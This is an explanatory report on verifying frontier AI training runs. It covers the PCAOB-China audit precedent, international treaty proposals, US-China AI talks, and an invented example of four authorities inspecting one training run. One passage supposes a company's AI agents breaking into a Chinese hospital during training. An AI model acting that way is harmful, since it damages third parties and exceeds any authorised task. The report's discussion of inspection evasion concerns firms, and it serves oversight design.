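The United States has already spent years trying to inspect private firms over another government's objections. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Foreign auditors of these companies also had to register with the board. Chinese authorities refused to allow full inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and the risk that audit papers contained state secrets. A 2013 agreement let the board request documents for investigations, but not carry out regular inspections.

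In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would bar a company's shares from American trading if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board couldn't inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. In December 2021 the board formally found that China was blocking its inspections, which put about 200 companies at risk of a trading ban.

In August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It let the board alone choose which firms and audits to inspect. The board's staff could see complete audit papers, keep what they needed and question anyone involved in the audits. They could view but not copy some sensitive information, such as personal data. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first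 time.

The inspectors examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and found serious faults in seven. The sample was tiny and the board picks audits partly by risk, so the result doesn't represent Chinese auditing in general. But before these inspections, nobody outside the firms could have documented those faults. The following year the board fined three Chinese firms and four people a total of $7.9 million.

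The board had not issued another finding against China by the end of 2025. Access still depends on China's cooperation, and two years of obstruction would revive the threat of a trading ban. Anyone using this case as a model should check the board's latest position.

The most useful lesson for AI is the effect of pressure. Twenty years of legal argument achieved little, but the agreement came within two years of a law that threatened something China wanted. An AI law could make access to a market or to advanced chips depend on inspection. This would work less well on a developer that doesn't need the market. It would also require a promise that inspection brings some benefit, but Washington currently restricts chips to hold China back, whatever China lets inspectors see.

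The demand for inspections also came from only one side. American inspectors wanted to see Chinese firms that sold shares to Americans, and China did not ask to inspect auditors in New York. Any AI agreement between the two countries would have to let Chinese inspectors, or an international team with Chinese members, into American data centres.

### Who would inspect under the AI treaty proposals

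Some proposals would put inspectors in the data centre, while others would have them inspect the national regulator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies whole jurisdictions, much as the UN's aviation agency audits each country's oversight of its airlines. A certified state would license and inspect its own developers. The other members would refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified states, and would withhold chips and other inputs from those states.

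This would protect secrets well, because no international inspector would have to read a training method. It would also leave inspection to national regulators, who have legal power over the firms. But a certificate shows only that a state has suitable rules and staff, not that a particular sandbox is closed. If the organisation reviewed each state every two years, eight consecutive 87-day runs could take place between reviews.

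*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) emphasises equipment more. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, some built into chips, some attached to them and some relying on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A state that defeated one layer would still have to get past the others. Many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to break them.

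The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require members to keep all but very small clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities, and provide for challenge inspections.

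| Proposal | Who inspects | Who hears first | What national regulators keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | National or international inspectors | The state, which has to approve the visit | Most rules on firms; the paper leaves the institution's design open |
| Scher and Thiergart | International inspectors, with cameras and later chip-based checks | The state that hosts the data centre | Their own rules, which could use the same methods |
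| Trager and colleagues | An international body audits the state; the state inspects firms | The state, for an audit; the firm's regulator sets notice for the firm | Licensing, inspection and penalties |
| Baker and colleagues | Monitoring devices, backed by inspectors and insiders | The state, when it agrees to the devices | Rules outside the agreement |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A new international body | The host government | Enforcing the ban at home and helping the inspectors |

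Under MIRI's limit, the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier examples would be 300 times too large, so inspectors would need to find out whether anyone was training at all, rather than whether the run's sandbox was secure. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, before a team that gave 12 hours' notice had landed. A cluster of sixteen chips, the draft's approximate limit for an unmonitored cluster, would need five years. The treaty would therefore depend much more on tracking chips than on arriving quickly.

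MIRI's critics can reasonably reply that such a treaty depends on the trust it is supposed to create. The United States and China would each have to reveal where its chips are before knowing whether the other had hidden some. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will from the start. Certification requires less of governments, so it is easier to agree on but also easier to satisfy without changing much.

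### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have agreed to much less than any of these proposals. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks. Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident the channel would cover and what the notices would contain.

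By mid-November the channel still wasn't working. Officials had been relying largely on direct contact between senior people, according to a Reuters report carried in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods would help each government test its own companies' models better, but wouldn't give it access to the other country's models.

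Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They announced no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

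None of these accounts mentions inspections. Trump had ruled out something close to them in September, when he told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The governments scheduled their next dialogue for 27 November (Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

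A quick call over the channel could still prevent a crisis if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital during training and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. But the officials making the call would have to know about the break-in. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that no American federal law requires developers to report such incidents. In China, several agencies share the oversight, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand a company's logs. Delo puts the American testing institute's annual budget at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

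Neither government could have reported the Medicare breach over a hotline while OpenAI didn't know about it. A domestic duty to check logs would give the two governments something to report. It would also give each country experience of examining training runs at home, which both would need before they could inspect each other's.

Until a treaty exists, only the first column below applies to the AI Office, Ohio and UK AISI. A planner who expects a treaty while an agreement is in force can use the other two columns to see which of its clauses would have to change.

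| | Firm under ordinary regulation | State under a treaty | Private firm under a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | From the authority to the firm, sometimes none | From the inspectorate to the government; 12 hours before arrival in a chemical challenge inspection | From the inspectorate to the national authority, then to the firm |
| Lead | An authority with legal power over the firm | The international inspectorate, with the state's escorts | The inspectorate for the treaty's question; the national authority for entry |
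| Secrecy | Trade-secret law and limits on sharing | Managed access, with exceptions for national security | Both, so the firm and the state can each object |
| Refusal | A subpoena, a warrant or a fine | No court order; the state offers another way to answer, or breaks the treaty | The national authority seeks a warrant; if it fails, the state has to offer another way |
| Sanction | Fines, lawsuits and loss of the market | Loss of treaty rights, trade measures, referral to the Security Council | The state punishes the firm; other members can punish a state that doesn't |

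## A worked example: one training run and four authorities

The case below is invented, but the laws and events that named sources describe are real. An American firm trains a new model on 100,000 chips in Ohio, New York and Ireland and intends to sell it in Europe. The run uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP, starts on 1 February 2027 and lasts 87 days. Four authorities want to inspect it:

- the European Commission, through its AI Office, under the AI Act
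- New York's oversight office in the Department of Financial Services
- a federal body that can enter American data centres and demand records
- UK AISI, by agreement with the firm.

New York's office gets some advance notice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop a frontier model in the state. They renew the statement every two years, so a firm could complete several training runs between filings.

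No federal body has the powers in this example. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), neither the export control agency nor the federal testing institute can even require firms to report AI incidents. Two bills in Congress would not cover a run in progress. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to review a model, but only before release or after a substantial change. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The run in this example meets the cost threshold, at about $417 million in chip time, but not the earnings threshold, because the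 model is unfinished and has no revenue.

The example avoids legal disputes by assuming that the firm has agreed in writing to admit all four authorities to its sites and let them test unfinished checkpoints. The authorities share a coordinator who is not employed by any of them.

### The timetable

In this version, the federal body leads and the other three repeat parts of its work. The last column gives the share of the run complete at the end of each day.

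| Date in 2027 | Step | What happens | Run complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Chip contract | The firm reserves its chips, which starts the two-week notification period | 0% |
| 19 January | Run notification | The firm notifies the Commission and sends copies to the other three | 0% |
| 22 January | Choice of lead | Nobody has objected to the federal body, which the coordinator proposed two days earlier | 0% |
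| 1 February | Training starts | The lead orders the firm to preserve its records and send daily hashes | 1% |
| 17 February | Inter-authority notice | The lead sends its plan and the date to two people at each of the other authorities | 20% |
| 22 February | Inspection notice | The firm gets 48 hours' warning | 25% |
| 24 February | Visit | Inspectors enter all three sites, stay three days, then work remotely until 23 March | 28% |
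| 31 March | Shared draft | Each authority lodges its own notes with the coordinator, then reads the lead's draft | 68% |
| 5 April | Comments | The authorities and the firm send corrections and objections | 74% |
| 6 to 12 April | Second checks | The other three repeat the tests they still doubt | 75% to 82% |
| 15 April | Separate conclusions | Each authority decides what it has found and what to do | 85% |
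| 28 April | Training ends | | 100% |

The federal body leads because it can compel the firm to hand over records at two of the three sites and has the staff to understand them. On 18 February New York objects that the plan includes no test of the automatic stop, and the lead adds one the same day.

At the gate, the inspectors check the firm's representatives against a list of names they received in advance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a case that shows why. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of machines they had already shipped, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. The inspectors in the example therefore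 also check that the machines they count are running.

The visit lasts only three days because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, physical inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The daily hashes cover the weeks in between.

Each of the four authorities should also explain in its conclusion when it stopped testing and why. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains that developers decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing without having to disclose those decisions. Inspectors make the same choices, and two authorities may disagree only because one stopped earlier.

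### The same run under three designs

Without coordination, the firm notifies only the Commission. It calls its chip contract provisional and counts the two weeks from the day its chips pass the threshold, so it sends the notice on 17 February, 29 days later than in the timetable above. Each authority then does its own full inspection. If an authority first hears of the run on day 40 and needs three weeks to prepare and four to inspect, its inspection ends after the training does.

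Under full deference, the federal body inspects alone and the other three adopt its report on 31 March. They reach their conclusions 15 days sooner than under the timetable above, which leaves more time to fix a fault.

The comparison below reuses the earlier miss rates and rests on these assumptions:

- A full inspection takes 20 inspectors 20 working days.
- Each inspection misses 20% of violations, and half of those leave no trace in the firm's records.
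- The riskiest quarter of the work contains 60% of the violations, and the rest are spread evenly.
- Without coordination, 10% of violations are in places that every authority leaves to another.
- With spot checks, each of the other three sends five people to work beside the lead for 15 days and repeat tests for five more. Each rechecks a different quarter of the work, and UK AISI takes the riskiest.
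- Six people know the date of a visit that their own authority plans. The coordinator also knows it under the second and third designs.

| | No coordination | Full deference | Lead with spot checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector-days | 1,600 | 400 | 700 |
| Days of disruption (separate teams on the same day count separately) | 80 | 20 | 35 |
| People who know a date before the firm does | 24, six for each visit | 7 | 13 |
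| Chance of missing a given violation | 19% | 20% | 12% |

Spot checks look best here because the example assumes that some violations fall into a gap between the four separate inspections. Without that gap, the separate inspections would miss only 10% of violations, fewer than spot checks would. They lose this advantage once about 2.5% of violations fall into the gap, and a single forgotten network filter could account for more than that.

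The spot checks also make the inspection date more likely to leak. If each person who knows the date has a 2% chance of leaking it, the firm finds out early 23% of the time, compared with 13% under full deference. Without coordination, the date of any one visit has an 11% chance of leaking, and there is a 38% chance that at least one of the four dates leaks.

Most of the benefit comes from the first spot check. UK AISI's recheck of the riskiest quarter lowers the miss rate from 20% to 15%, and the other two spot checks together lower it only to 12%. The authorities would do better to use evidence beyond the firm's own files. Suppose UK AISI checks the riskiest quarter against the cloud company's bills and interviews staff, and finds half of the violations there that left no trace in the firm's records. The lead and UK AISI would then miss just under 12% of violations using 500 inspector-days,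 slightly less than all four authorities miss using 700 when they read only the firm's files.

Even the cheapest design needs a better-funded lead than the United States has. At the $1,500 a day used earlier, the lead's 400 inspector-days cost $600,000. The Associated Press reports that the actual federal institute receives $10 million a year, and $600,000 is 6% of that.

There is some evidence on how much disruption a single lead authority causes. According to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission dealt with about 180 AI products between 2021 and 2025, and 95% launched without a delay caused by its involvement. It made a median of three recommendations per product. But these are the regulator's own figures, and they come from mostly voluntary talks before launch. The Commission also doesn't certify that a product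 complies with the law, according to William Fry's *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026). It would be much harder for a firm to accommodate 20 inspectors asking for its logs.

### The lead finds nothing, but an engineer has reported a fault

Suppose the lead's draft of 31 March concludes that the automatic stop works. The next day, with 69% of the run complete, an engineer in Ohio contacts the AI Office through its whistleblower tool, one of several reporting channels that Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The engineer says the stop was off for nine days in February and that staff switched it back on when the inspection notice arrived. The lead and UK AISI both found it working because they tested it after that.

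The AI Office has to weigh a clean report from the lead inspector against a tip. Suppose it first put the chance of such a fault at 30%. If the lead misses 20% of faults and never reports one that isn't there, its clean report lowers the chance to 8%. If a tip like this is ten times as likely when the fault is real as when it isn't, the tip raises the chance to 46%, which is easily enough to justify a check but not a fine.

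Under full deference, the AI Office might be unable to make the check. It has accepted the federal inspection as its own and kept the right to inspect only after an incident, and a disabled stop isn't an incident until something goes wrong. Under the spot-check design, it may inspect whenever it has specific evidence against a finding. It could then proceed like this:

1. It keeps the tip among the few officials who need it, because so few engineers knew about the switch that even a summary could identify the source.
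2. By 5 April it comments that it doesn't accept the finding on the automatic stop. EU secrecy rules may prevent it from giving the American lead its evidence, but it can still disagree.
3. It asks the firm for the full settings history of every sandbox control at all three sites since 1 February, so that the request doesn't point to one switch.
4. It compares those files with the daily hashes to see whether anyone has altered them since February.

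The AI Office would have an answer by 12 April, with 16 days of training left. If the history shows no gap, the tip may be wrong, or the log may have been false from the start. Interviews with other staff could help determine which.

A tip could just as easily reach a state. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The coordination agreement should therefore give every authority one recheck per run that it doesn't have to explain. If authorities use these rechecks routinely, the firm can't treat one as a sign that an authority has received a tip.

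### The run moves to a government laboratory

Suppose instead that the US government takes over the project on 16 March, with 51% of the run complete, and moves the latest checkpoint to a laboratory it owns. About 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training remain, which is 15 times the EU's notification threshold.

The Commission can't threaten the laboratory with a fine based on turnover, because the laboratory sells nothing, and it may not count as a provider under the AI Act. New York probably can't give orders to a federal laboratory. UK AISI's agreement was with the firm, not the laboratory. The federal body may still be able to enter, but it now works for the laboratory's owner, so the other three authorities should only take note of its later findings.

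*Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes domestic regulators, which are strongest at direct enforcement within their territory, from multilateral bodies, which are strongest at verification. The Commission, New York and UK AISI have lost most of their power to enforce, so they need to protect their remaining ability to verify. They have the hashes and evidence copies up to 16 March, and the lead has finished 15 of its 20 days. If the firm also gave them a hash of the checkpoint it handed over, they could later confirm which checkpoint the laboratory started from.

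For anything after that date, they have to negotiate managed access with the government, as they would with any state. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could help, and Scher and Thiergart note that both have a strong precedent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors visit a building during construction to check for hidden rooms, as is done in nuclear inspection. It is too late to do this for the current laboratory, but it would be useful for the next one.

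The move may slow the run. If the laboratory has only 50,000 chips of the same type, the remaining 43 days of work would take 86, and training would end around 10 June. The authorities would gain six weeks to negotiate but couldn't insist on anything.

They could have prepared for this with a transfer clause in the firm's agreement. It would require seven days' notice before anyone else takes over the run, a final set of hashes, and a list of open faults for the new operator. The government could order the firm to ignore the clause, but the three outside authorities could keep sharing what they learn. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes binding global coordination as unrealistic while governments distrust each other, but sees value in partial coordination among willing governments.

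### Signs that an agreement is failing

These four signs show up in the authorities' own paperwork, so anyone with access to it can check a real agreement for them.

| Sign | What to count | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late notices | Hours between one authority fixing a date and the others hearing of it | The others' help wasn't needed, and the visit had to stay secret |
| Objections never used | Objections for each plan and draft | The lead's work is good |
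| Identical reports | Shared wording and shared mistakes | The facts were simple |
| Repeated requests for the same file | Times the firm supplies each file | The file had changed |

OpenAI and Anthropic may already be getting repeated requests for the same files. The Commission's two rounds of questions didn't overlap much. According to ECO, the first covered topics such as the use of outside experts, and the second asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. But several American states were investigating too, and nobody seems to be counting how often the companies send out the same file.

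One inspection without an objection is weak evidence that the authorities read the draft carefully. If a careful reader would object to one draft in five, and three careful authorities read ten drafts each, the chance that none of them ever objects is about 0.1% (0.8^30). If a careful reader would object to only one draft in 20, the chance is 21%, so a lack of objections is informative only when drafts often contain something worth disputing.

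### A trial exercise

The authorities can look for the same signs before they inspect a real run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of the largest data centres, and suggests that inspectors could inspect only randomly chosen chips or racks to protect trade secrets. A coordination exercise could be even simpler, using the records of a finished run and a few racks that the firm can spare for two days.

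An organiser from outside the four authorities prepares the test:

- The organiser plants ten faults, such as three missing days of logs, a filter that opened for a week and a rack of dummy servers.
- The lead's draft contains a deliberate mistake, to see whether anyone objects.
- One authority receives an invented whistleblower's report that contradicts the draft.
- Each authority hears a different false date for a second visit. If the firm's staff start preparing for one of those dates, the organiser knows which authority let it slip.
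- The organiser records when each notice arrives, and the firm records every request for a file.

Ten faults are too few to measure an authority's miss rate, since one that normally misses 20% would still find all ten about 11% of the time. It is more informative to compare which faults the authorities miss. If two of them each miss exactly two faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they miss the same two is only 1 in 45. If they do miss the same two, they should look for a common cause, such as shared test software or the same incomplete log, before either relies on the other's work.
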